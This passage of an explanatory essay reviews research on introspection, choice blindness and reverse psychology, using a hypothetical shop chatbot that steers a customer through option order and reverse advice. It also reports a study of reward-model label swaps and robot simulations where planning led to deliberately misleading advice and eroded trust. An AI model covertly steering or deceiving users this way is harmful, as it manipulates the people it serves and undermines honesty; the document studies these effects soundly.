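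A gap between people's estimates of an effect on themselves and on others also doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Suppose that 100 viewers each say an advert moves the average viewer by 10 points on some scale and moves them personally by 4. Both estimates can't be right for the whole group, because if each viewer moved by 4 points, the average would be 4. But the viewers may be right about themselves and overestimate the effect on everyone else.

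The gap is still a reason to distrust people who say that nothing influenced them. The psychologists Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler have tested one explanation for the blind spot, which is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, and for bias in others by watching what they do. If influences often leave no trace in a person's thoughts, finding none there is only weak evidence that nothing influenced them. In an invented example, a chatbot influences 100 customers and leaves another 100 unaffected, and 90 of the first group and 95 of the second say it had no effect on them. Of the 185 who deny any influence, 90 are mistaken, and their denials sound just like the true ones. A denial therefore lowers the chance that the chatbot influenced a customer only from 50% to about 49%.

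### What the critics say

Critics began replying to Nisbett and Wilson within about a year. Some complained that the pair had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. Others objected to the statistics in the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis found evidence that its participants did have some access to their own reasons. Each correlation in the table above is also rough, because it rests on only five facts about the applicant.

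The most thorough critique of claims about unconscious influence is *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 review by the psychologists Newell and Shanks. They examined several lines of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. They attribute many of the claims to poor tests of awareness. A good test, they argue, must be reliable, so that politeness or a wish to please the experimenter doesn't affect the answers. It must take place during the choice or straight after it, and give people enough cues to remember what they knew. Most importantly, it must ask about the information that actually drove the choice.

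By that standard, position was the wrong thing to ask about. Shoppers mostly looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the last, and the pairs are identical, she will end up with the rightmost. Her reason, that it seemed at least as good as the others, is then true. Position was a distant cause that affected only the order in which she looked, so she had no grounds to think of it as her own reason. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had made this argument in 1978. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that Thursday unconsciously influenced the choice.

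*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, makes a related objection. It argues that introspection is supposed to inform people about the process of deciding, not about what caused that process, so sceptics are wrong to fault it for not revealing those causes.

These objections do a good deal to defend the shopper's self-knowledge, but they give much less reason to think she would notice someone steering her. Suppose a letting agent knows that people tend to take the last flat they see, so he saves the one he most wants to let for the final viewing. The tenant compares the flats sensibly and can explain afterwards exactly how she did it, but she doesn't know that the order of the viewings decided her choice. Anyone who controls which options people see, or in what order, can steer them through distant causes without interfering with their reasoning.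 If people can't detect such causes by introspection, they will have to learn about them in some other way.

Newell and Shanks have a stronger case against the claim that outsiders know as much about the causes of a choice as the person who made it. They cite several later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. They also defend experts, whose accounts of their own judgements often looked poor. Among 13 stockbrokers, for instance, the importance they said they gave to each piece of information correlated only 0.34 with its actual importance in their choices. But researchers had usually asked for these ratings only once, at the end of a long series of cases. In another study, family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients and, ten months later, tried to recognise their own decision pattern among 12. Of these doctors, 48% included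 it in their top three, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Where self-reports are accurate

The best recent evidence on the critics' side is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people. In the main studies, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and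 0.82.

Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, did worse than the person. So people weren't just applying common sense or watching their own behaviour, and they passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had used only the most important one. Morris and colleagues also explain that older studies made people look worse by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40% of their own participants did.

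But nobody was steering these participants, and the questionnaire named every attribute the researchers had varied. If the researchers had swayed people by always showing the more expensive home second, the answers about kitchens and traffic wouldn't have revealed it.

People might notice more of the hidden factors in their choices if they knew where to look. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people fail to report many mental processes only because they aren't paying attention to them. The title refers to an experiment in which people absorbed in a task failed to notice a gorilla walking by. Morris admits that there is very little direct evidence for the idea. If it is correct, practice might help Ruth notice that she is warming to a book because it came up last, though it wouldn't tell her why the chatbot had put it there.

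The claim that people don't know why they choose is therefore too broad. They can often say how much they cared about the price or length of a book, so Ruth's account of that is useful evidence. They are bad at identifying causes that don't look like reasons, such as the order of the options or something missing from the list, and they can forget that they ever held a different opinion. Even if Ruth is right that none of these affected her, her saying so is little evidence of it.

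## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

A card trick can show that a particular person is confabulating, which the stockings study could not. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, let people choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. If someone then praises a feature that only the rejected photograph has, that feature can't be the reason for their original choice. Choice blindness is defined as the failure to report such a swap, and researchers still argue about whether people who don't report it have noticed it.

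### The card trick

An experimenter showed each participant two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. He had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. It was usually the chosen one, but on three of the 15 rounds he passed the participant the hidden copy of the other face and covered the chosen photograph with his sleeve. After about two seconds with no face in view, the participant picked up the card and explained the choice while looking at the woman they had not chosen.

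The experiment had 120 participants. Two saw how the trick worked, and the other 118 went through 354 swaps in total. They showed some sign of noticing at the time in only 46 of these (13%). Even participants who had unlimited time and saw very different-looking pairs caught no more than 27%. Including every swap that participants identified in interviews afterwards raises the overall detection rate to at most 26%. Some of these detections depended on earlier ones, because people who catch one swap start watching for the next.

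The interviews began with vague questions and became more pointed. If the experimenters had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one extra detection. They also described the trick to people who had shown no suspicion, as if it came from another experiment, and asked whether they would notice it. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would.

People explained the swapped choices much as they explained the real ones, with about the same length, detail, emotion and confidence. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photo they were holding wasn't smiling. Because of this similarity, Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may confabulate their ordinary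 explanations too. But the similarity is weak evidence for this, since a made-up reason can sound just like a true one. The studies of home choices, in which people accurately reported what had mattered to them, count against the idea.

Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if the task had been to look for them. So the 13% applies to people with no reason to be suspicious.

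### Morals and votes

Losing track of which stranger's face one preferred has few consequences, and the same is true of tastes and smells. When consumer goods were swapped after people had chosen between them by taste or smell, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps, according to *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund University in Sweden. One might expect people to keep better track of their moral opinions.

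Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a second version in which two statements had the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so a person who had firmly opposed surveillance now seemed to favour it. The experimenters had participants read the statement aloud, restated the position to them, and asked for their reasons.

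Participants corrected 41% of the reversals straight away, and the figure rises to about 47% if it includes cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. But 69% of participants let at least one reversal pass, and many of them argued coherently for the side they had just opposed. Almost none of those who corrected a reversal realized that someone had caused it; they said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

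In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested choice blindness in voters during the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While each of 113 people filled in a questionnaire about issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as petrol tax, the experimenter secretly prepared a copy that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that placed them with the opposing coalition.

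Their voting intentions moved too. On a 100-millimetre line between the two coalitions, they shifted by an average of 16 millimetres towards the false result, compared with less than 2 millimetres in a control group with unaltered answers. The paper's headline figure is that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who started undecided and picked a side. Ten per cent switched coalitions, and 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided. Those are still large shifts for a single conversation, although people stated their new intentions right after accepting the false total and might have changed their minds again by election day.

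The same trick failed to change voters' minds in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), trained magicians posed as researchers in Buenos Aires a week before the 2015 presidential election. The 56 participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they discussed. None of those who had named a candidate at the start switched. Their main explanations were that they could never bring themselves to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they really believed.

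In an online version, 2,472 people finished a questionnaire in which the software had altered two of their answers. They caught 45% of the alterations, counting any altered answer they wanted to change as caught. But they also wanted to change about 7% of their unaltered answers, and correcting for these false alarms suggests that they caught about 41%. Afterwards, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

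It isn't clear why the Swedes shifted and the Argentines didn't. The Argentine campaign was very polarised, and the questions were about support for the outgoing president rather than left and right, so people may have had firmer loyalties. The false result was also easier to dismiss online, because participants got it from a message about a complex algorithm instead of adding up the answers themselves.

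The online participants also rated their confidence in each answer when it was shown to them again. When they let an altered answer stand, their confidence averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, though by "unconscious" they mean only that people acted as if they were unaware. Confidence would also be lower if some people had noticed the change but didn't bother to correct it.

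In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) tried a milder alteration shortly before the 2016 US election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, and the experimenters moved many of the more extreme ratings towards the middle. The participants they met in New York corrected 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% of these participants justified a total that made them look open-minded. One who had favoured Clinton said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." In an online version with 498 people, Clinton and Trump supporters were about equally likely to make corrections.

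But the alterations made no detectable difference to participants' later overall ratings of the candidates in either experiment. People defended a moderate position and still preferred their own candidate about as strongly as the control group did. "Open-minded" is also a compliment, and Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people might have reacted differently if the experimenters had called them wishy-washy.

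### Whether a false choice changes later preferences

Voting intentions are a demanding test because people have many other reasons for them. A preference between two strangers' faces should be easier to change. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people in Singapore chose between faces on a computer. In ten rounds they only chose. In five they also explained their choice, and in another five the computer showed them the face they had not chosen and they explained why they had picked it. Participants reported 17% of these swaps at the time. A few minutes later they rated every face separately, in random order.

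The study measured how much more attractive people found the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings. Among the 25 people who also took part in a follow-up, this gap averaged 0.68 when they had only chosen a face, 0.91 when they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 when they had explained choosing the face they had actually rejected. Defending a face shifted their preferences towards it, even if they had rejected it, but on average they still preferred their real choice. When they rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were nearly equal, at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55.

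Taya and colleagues also point out a flaw in two earlier studies by Johansson's group that found such changes. Participants in those studies always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so a habit of rating the first face higher would have looked like a new preference.

Shifts in political attitudes may last longer. Strandberg and colleagues cite their own 2018 study, in which people who had accepted altered political answers still held shifted attitudes a week later. Perhaps people remember arguing for a policy better than they remember praising a stranger's face. But a week is a short time, and whether defending a choice can make it one's own is a separate question.

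### People who rate AI answers

Companies train chatbots partly on human comparisons, in which a rater reads two AI answers to the same message and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choices.

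Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with only the answer they had picked and a request to write down why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

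Their written reasons varied more than that figure suggests. In 42 cases (21%), the reasons were based on the answer that the rater had not picked. One rater, who had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, praised the "specific and accurate information" in a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet. In another 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the answer that the rater had picked, although it was no longer on the screen. The remaining 71 gave reasons such as "Good response. I like it", which were too vague to trace to either answer.

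Only about a fifth of the justifications were clearly confabulated. The picture experiments by Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as reporting the swap if it clearly referred to the original choice. If all 69 such cases in Wu's study met that standard, the detection rate would be 43.5% instead of 9%. Many raters probably also had only weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels on just 56% of pairs, when chance would give 50%.

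A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. For each pair, training works to reduce the loss −log σ(*c* − *r*), where *c* is the model's score for the chosen answer, *r* is its score for the rejected one, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the model scores a good answer 2 points above a bad one and the label is correct, the loss is about 0.13, and training changes little. Swapping the label raises the loss to about 2.13, and training then pushes the bad answer's score up and the good one's down.

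Wu then trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping some of its labels at random. In the smaller of two models, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. In the larger model, which had 2 billion parameters, it took about 33%. Developers usually check how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly. In the smaller model, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, so a developer could easily miss the damage. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. Swapping labels on the closest pairs did more harm than swapping them on clear ones, and raters are probably least likely to notice swaps on close pairs.

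These results don't show that anyone is swapping real raters' choices. Rating platforms normally store only the click, and many keep both answers on the screen. The trained models were also much smaller than those that companies use, and larger ones may tolerate more errors. The experiment does suggest that raters could not be relied on to notice if a bug or an attacker reversed their labels. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which a scoring bug had changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all cases. People found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

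### Noticing without saying so

Grassi and colleagues doubt that most participants who stay silent about a swap are blind to their choices. They ran two experiments with 64 people in total. Each person chose between two pictures on a computer 30 times, and on eight of those trials was shown the wrong picture as their choice. One group chose between colour photographs and the other between black-and-white faces, much like those in the 2005 experiment. Afterwards the experimenters explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

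| | Photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

The photograph results are hard to explain as blindness. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. So a person can fluently defend a choice while knowing they never made it. An experimenter who relied on what people said at the time would have missed this covert detection and counted all ten as blind.

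The evidence for covert detection is much weaker with faces. People later picked out only 29% of the face swaps they had not reported, and mistakenly picked out 9% of unswapped pairs. The paper's overall estimate, that about two thirds of unreported swaps were covert detections, combines 115 out of 138 for photographs with 20 out of 68 for faces. People may have noticed more face swaps at the time and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or they may never have noticed them.

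Participants' pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones in both experiments, whether or not they reported the swap. In the face experiment, this happened even with swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. The photograph experiment had only 16 usable trials of this kind, from 11 people, which is too few to tell. Grassi and colleagues take the widening as a sign of surprise, and so of noticing. An earlier eye-tracking study also found that pupils widened on unreported swaps, but the researchers attributed this to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Pupil size can't show which interpretation is right, and neither could the drop in confidence found in Argentina.

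Eight swaps also give people many chances to become suspicious. Only 10 of 41 people reported the first swapped photograph at the time, while 31 picked it out afterwards. By then they had seen seven more swaps and heard an explanation, so some may have worked out which pairs were swapped rather than remembered noticing them. Grassi and colleagues accept that this could have affected the answers.

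It is also unclear how far the finding applies to the card trick. A wrong picture on a screen has an obvious innocent explanation, but a photograph that changes in someone's hand does not, so participants might doubt their memory, or notice the switch and be reluctant to accuse the experimenter. Hall and colleagues, in the study of moral opinions, had already argued that people were unlikely to be hiding much, because they seemed sincerely surprised when the experimenters explained the trick. This is a fair argument about the people who looked surprised, but it relies on the experimenters' impressions. There is good evidence of covert detection with memorable photographs on a screen, but covert detection in the original trick is still only a plausible guess.

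For training data, it hardly matters whether a rater misses a swap or notices it and says nothing. In Wu's experiment, nine raters described the swaps in a final questionnaire even though they had objected to none of them. Wu points out that rating platforms collect labels, so an uncorrected wrong label does the same damage whether or not the rater noticed it. The difference matters more to customers. If Ruth orders the detective story and the confirmation page thanks her for choosing the saga, she might notice, say nothing, and cancel the order that evening. A shop that counted only complaints would wrongly record her as satisfied.

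### What makes people notice and speak up

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice a swap more easily when the two options are very different. In the 2005 experiment, the similarity of the faces made no difference. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported fewer swaps between similarly attractive faces, but similarity in beauty ratings had no reliable effect with photographs.

Strong preferences improve detection more consistently. In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, people who were surer of their choice were more likely to report a swap. In the study of moral opinions, people corrected more reversals of opinions they had rated strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals of opinions rated at the ends of the scale. The online voters in Argentina caught about a quarter of the alterations to lukewarm opinions and far more of those to strong ones. In both studies,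 though, altering a strong opinion also meant moving the answer further, so people may have been reacting partly to the size of the change. People who said they had strong moral convictions in general corrected no more reversals than others, and Hall and colleagues found the same for politically engaged Swedish voters.

Raising the stakes has had surprisingly little effect on how often people notice swaps. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a prize draw for correct choices, but this had no detectable effect on how many swaps they reported. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents caught 11.1% of swaps at the time if the choice was relevant to them and 9.5% if it was less relevant. But Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of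 swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Familiarity may matter more than stakes here, since children know which chocolate they like and people know whether they have cheated.

People also become more likely to notice swaps as they are repeated. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people caught 35% of the first alterations to their ratings and 47% of the third.

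Finally, people report more changes when they are invited to. The American voters corrected 12% of altered ratings when talking to a researcher, and 41% online, where the instructions asked them to take a second look at their answers. The two versions differed in other ways too, and people may find a software error more believable than a paper form that changes by itself. In the Singapore study, 12 of the 32 participants reported a swap while it was happening. Another 12 mentioned swaps when the experimenters asked about problems with the task, and 26 in all said yes once they heard that some participants had received the wrong faces. Some of those 26 may have been guessing, but everyone had received wrong faces, so there is no false alarm rate from which to estimate how many.

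### Swapping an outcome and steering a choice

In all these experiments, people made a choice before anyone interfered with it, so they could compare the outcome with that choice if they remembered it. A chatbot that steers Ruth towards the saga starts before she has chosen, so she may have no earlier choice for the saga to contradict. That makes steering harder to notice than a swap. But Ruth has more reason to be suspicious than the participants had, because people know that shops push some products and don't expect a photograph to change in their hand. The 13% and 9% figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people would notice a chatbot steering them.

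The reasons people give also differ. Someone who praises the dark hair of a woman they rejected can't be giving the real cause of their choice. But if the chatbot convinces Ruth that the saga is well written and she buys it for that reason, her explanation is true, though it leaves out why she came to believe that.

A chatbot that kept a record of past conversations could do something much closer to a swap. It might tell Ruth that she said last month she loved family sagas, when she had called them dull. She could check this against her memory, but so could the people who accepted altered questionnaires, and many of them went on to explain opinions they had never expressed.

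## Reverse psychology: using a person's resistance to steer them

Ruth's chatbot could also use her resistance to steer her. Suppose it has a record of her earlier visits, when she usually bought something other than what it recommended. The shop wants to sell her the family saga, so the chatbot tells her to stick with detective stories, saying the saga is rather demanding for a train journey. Ruth notices that the chatbot is pushing her, decides she can judge that for herself, and buys the saga, as the shop wanted.

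Reverse psychology means advocating one option to get someone to choose the other. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) calls it strategic self-anticonformity, because the steerer publicly argues against their own private position as a tactic. In the paper's example, a physics teacher, Mr Benson, has a bright but lazy pupil, Shawn, whose older sister is top of the class. Encouragement doesn't work, so Mr Benson tells Shawn that he will always be in his sister's shadow. Shawn is furious, starts studying hard, and finishes second only to her.

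Honest advice can backfire in much the same way. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes how orders not to smoke or drink can lead people to do it just to prove that they still can. The people giving the orders want the opposite, but someone who saw only the result couldn't tell the failed advice from reverse psychology.

An ordinary lie works only if the target believes it. If the chatbot falsely tells Ruth that the detective story has sold out, she buys the saga because she believes the chatbot. Nail and colleagues acknowledge that reverse psychology is also deceptive. It misleads Ruth about what the shop wants, and it works only if she rejects the chatbot's advice.

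People who make dares are open about what they want someone to do. Anyone who dares Ruth to finish a 900-page saga is plainly inviting her to read it. Mr Benson's remark is fairly close to a dare. He predicts that Shawn will fall short but never advises him to stop working, and hurt pride, rather than a wish to defy advice, could explain the result.

### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people defend their freedom to choose. Reactance is the motive to resist, or do the opposite, when that freedom seems threatened. Fitzsimons and Lehmann explain in *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004) that the threatened option often becomes more attractive and the source of the threat less so. Reactance is stronger when the option is more attractive, when a larger share of the person's freedom is at stake, and when the threat is personal. For example, an order from a boss provokes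 more reactance than a shop that has run out of an ice cream flavour.

One of Brehm's examples shows how a steerer could use this. Mr Smith often plays golf on Sunday afternoons and occasionally potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday, Mrs Smith announces that he will have to play golf because she needs him out of the house, and now he most wants to be in his workshop. If she had secretly wanted him to choose the workshop, telling him to play golf would have been an effective way to make him want to. Reactance may also play a part when people grow less attached to a book after learning that a chatbot was promoting it.

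On average, controlling language has a small effect on reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found a correlation of 0.20 between the two. If equal numbers of people read a controlling message and a gentler one, and their reactance scores followed a bell curve, about 58% of the first group would score above the overall median, compared with 42% of the second. People who were angrier at a message also tended to be less persuaded by it, with a correlation of −0.23. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. The results broadly support reactance theory but vary widely between studies.

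For reverse psychology to work, the shop's advice to buy a detective story must make Ruth less likely to buy one. Weaker persuasion isn't enough, because if she merely ignores the advice, she buys whatever she would have bought anyway.

### Advice that produced its opposite

Fitzsimons and Lehmann came closest to testing this. They had students at the University of Pennsylvania read a recommendation for or against one of four proposed granola bars, then choose a bar. Two of the bars were clearly better than the others on taste and calories. In an experiment with 130 students, 71% chose one of the good bars when the magazine *Health and Fitness* recommended it, and 93% chose it when the magazine advised against it. When the advice came from a shopper at a taste test, it made almost no difference whether the shopper recommended the bar or advised against it (60% and 59%).

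In another experiment, the magazine always gave its opinion of that same bar. Among students who read advice against it, 95% chose it if they thought they might receive the bar they picked, compared with 44% if they thought they might receive one at random. This fits Brehm's theory, since the students who expected a random bar had no real freedom of choice to defend.

Two further experiments, one with granola bars and one with cars, also measured how prone each student was to reactance, using a questionnaire with items such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". The researchers split the students into a more reactant half and a less reactant half.

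| Share choosing the attractive option | Expert recommended it | Expert advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Granola bar, more reactant students | 53% | 79% |
| Granola bar, less reactant students | 63% | 36% |
| Car, more reactant students | 47% | 92% |
| Car, less reactant students | 53% | 52% |

The more reactant students moved away from the advice both times. The others followed it when choosing granola bars and ignored it when choosing cars. So a shop that tried reverse psychology on everyone would lose some sales because some customers would do as it suggested. To avoid this, it would have to know which customers would resist its advice.

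Each granola bar figure in the table comes from only about 30 students. The expert was also advising against something that most students probably liked already, so defying the expert led them back to their own first choice. It must be harder to get people to take something they don't like. In the first experiment, 124 of the 130 students chose one of the two good bars whatever advice they had read, so warning people against a poor bar did little to make them choose it. These experiments also involved honest advice that backfired, with nobody pretending to want the opposite of what they wanted. They show only that some people's resistance is strong enough for a steerer to use.

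### Who uses the tactic, and whether it works

MacDonald, Nail and Harper studied the tactic in *Do people use reverse psychology?* (2011). In their first study, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Reverse Psychology*, 159 people tried to describe a real occasion when they had argued for the opposite of what they wanted. Two independent raters accepted examples from 105 of them (66%), and people said they used the tactic more than once a month on average. Some wanted to change another person's behaviour. Others wanted reassurance, and understated their feelings so that a partner would affirm them more strongly.

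In their second study, Nail and colleagues described four tactics to 69 students and asked for examples of each. Twenty-six students (38%) gave a valid example of reverse psychology, compared with 47 valid examples of making an outrageous request first so that the real one looks modest, 38 of starting with a tiny request and building up, and 29 of disrupt-then-reframe, another established persuasion technique. The students' median estimate was that they used reverse psychology once every month and a half.

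The two studies show that many people think they use reverse psychology, but not that it works. People may remember their successes better than their failures, and they can't know what the other person would have done without it. Nail and colleagues write that the tactic can be effective, citing the 2011 paper. But according to Simply Psychology, no published study has randomly assigned people to hear either reverse psychology or a direct request and then recorded what they did.

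In paradoxical intention, a related method in therapy, a therapist might order a patient who is afraid of heights to go somewhere high and have a panic attack, which the patient often finds impossible. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl reported success with up to 75% of phobias. But Simply Psychology points out that these patients know what the therapist is doing and why, so the method doesn't depend on their misunderstanding the therapist's aim.

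There is better evidence that researchers can identify people who reject advice. Nail and colleagues describe an experiment by Koestner and others in which people bet on horse races with tips from credible experts. Those who scored high on wanting to avoid influence tended to reject the tips, even after losing an earlier bet.

### Why the target feels independent

Ruth notices several of the five things she could. She knows that the chatbot is a machine and that it is pushing her, but she is wrong about the direction, so she takes her refusal as proof that the push failed. She can truthfully say that she heard the advice, disliked it and made up her own mind, and she could not learn by introspection that the shop was counting on this. Someone who accepts the covertness thesis can still call this manipulation, because the shop's aim stayed hidden.

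Defying advice can also make people more confident in their decisions. In the granola bar experiment on free choice, students who expected a real choice and read advice against the good bar rated their confidence at 9.5 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.3 in the other groups. The more reactant students who read advice against the best car were also more confident than the rest, although the matching granola bar experiment found no such difference. These students were less satisfied with the experience of choosing, so they may well have been annoyed with the expert. But being annoyed with an adviser doesn't help people work out that the adviser wanted them to disobey.

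An experimenter who asks Ruth only whether the assistant was trying to influence her will miss her mistake, because she will say yes and the experimenter will count her as having noticed. Asking which book the assistant favoured would reveal the mistake, because she would wrongly name the detective story.

People's usual defences against slanted advice can also help the steerer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people expect slanted advice from a sycophantic AI system and correct for the slant. That is sensible when they know which way the advice leans. Ruth thinks it leans towards detective stories, so she corrects for that and moves towards the saga.

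She has a better chance of catching on if the chatbot changes its tune. Mr Benson tried encouragement first, so Shawn could have wondered why his teacher had suddenly given up on him. Nail and colleagues suggest using reverse psychology from the outset on habitual contrarians, and note that this may conceal the fact that the steerer is using a tactic at all. (They add that they don't generally recommend it.)

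### What suspicion does

Imagine a contrarian who, when choosing between A and B, does the opposite of any advice 70% of the time. A steerer who wants A recommends B, and gets A 70% of the time. Now suppose that the contrarian suspects the trick with probability *s*, and on those occasions follows the advice 70% of the time in order to thwart the steerer. Recommending B then produces A with probability

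0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s* = 0.7 − 0.4*s*.

The first term covers the occasions when the contrarian isn't suspicious, and the second covers those when the contrarian is suspicious and takes B 70% of the time and A 30%. If the steerer openly recommends A instead, the same reasoning puts the chance that the contrarian takes A at 0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7*s*, or 0.3 + 0.4*s*.

| Probability of suspicion, *s* | Chance of A if the steerer recommends B | Chance of A if the steerer recommends A |
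|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

At *s* = 0.5, both recommendations have the same result, so the advice doesn't help predict what the contrarian will do, and the steerer gains nothing by picking one over the other.

More suspicion than this helps the steerer again. A contrarian who always suspects a trick takes A 70% of the time when the steerer recommends A, so the steerer does exactly as well as with someone who suspects nothing. Simply Psychology calls this "reverse reverse" psychology. The steerer asks for what they really want and relies on the target to suspect a trick.

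Even at *s* = 0.5, the contrarian is safe only if the steerer can't tell when the contrarian is suspicious. Suppose the contrarian's messages become curt at those times. The steerer can then recommend A when the messages are curt and B when they are friendly, and again get A 70% of the time. A steerer who judges the mood correctly three times out of four gets A 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3).

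Suspicion protects people from reverse psychology only if it makes them hard to predict, and being unpredictable can lead to worse choices. Someone who would choose A nine times out of ten without advice might now choose it only half the time. Ignoring the advice and judging the options directly would be better, because the choice would then be the same whatever the steerer recommended.

### Robots and chatbots

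Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found the same contrast in a computer simulation. A robot and a human search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the human whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes extra time but prevents injury. The simulated human follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust in the robot, which ranges from 0 to 1. When they don't follow it, one version of the human does the opposite and the other uses their own judgement. At a trust of 0.3, the first version does the opposite 70% of the time, like the contrarian in the example above.

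When the robot assumed that the human was a contrarian, its best policy at low trust was to recommend the opposite of what would help. It also did better by lowering trust further, because a human with a trust of 0.5 is unpredictable, while one with a trust of 0.1 does the opposite of what the robot recommends nine times out of ten. A failure by the robot counted twice as heavily towards trust as a success, so bad advice was the fastest way to make the human predictable. In runs where trust started at 0.33 and the human really was a contrarian, average trust ended between 0.22 and 0.24. None of this happened when the robot assumed that a distrustful human would ignore it and use their own judgement.

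*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a simulated robot that advises a person on whether to wear protective gear. Its goal is to keep the person safe and finish quickly. When it estimates only a 6% chance of danger at a site, honest advice is to leave the gear off, but below a certain level of trust its best move is to recommend wearing it. The robot wasn't programmed to use reverse psychology, but its planning arrived at the tactic because the designers had assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are advised. Adding a reward for gaining trust widened the range of trust levels at which the robot gave honest advice. No real people took part in either of the paper's simulations.

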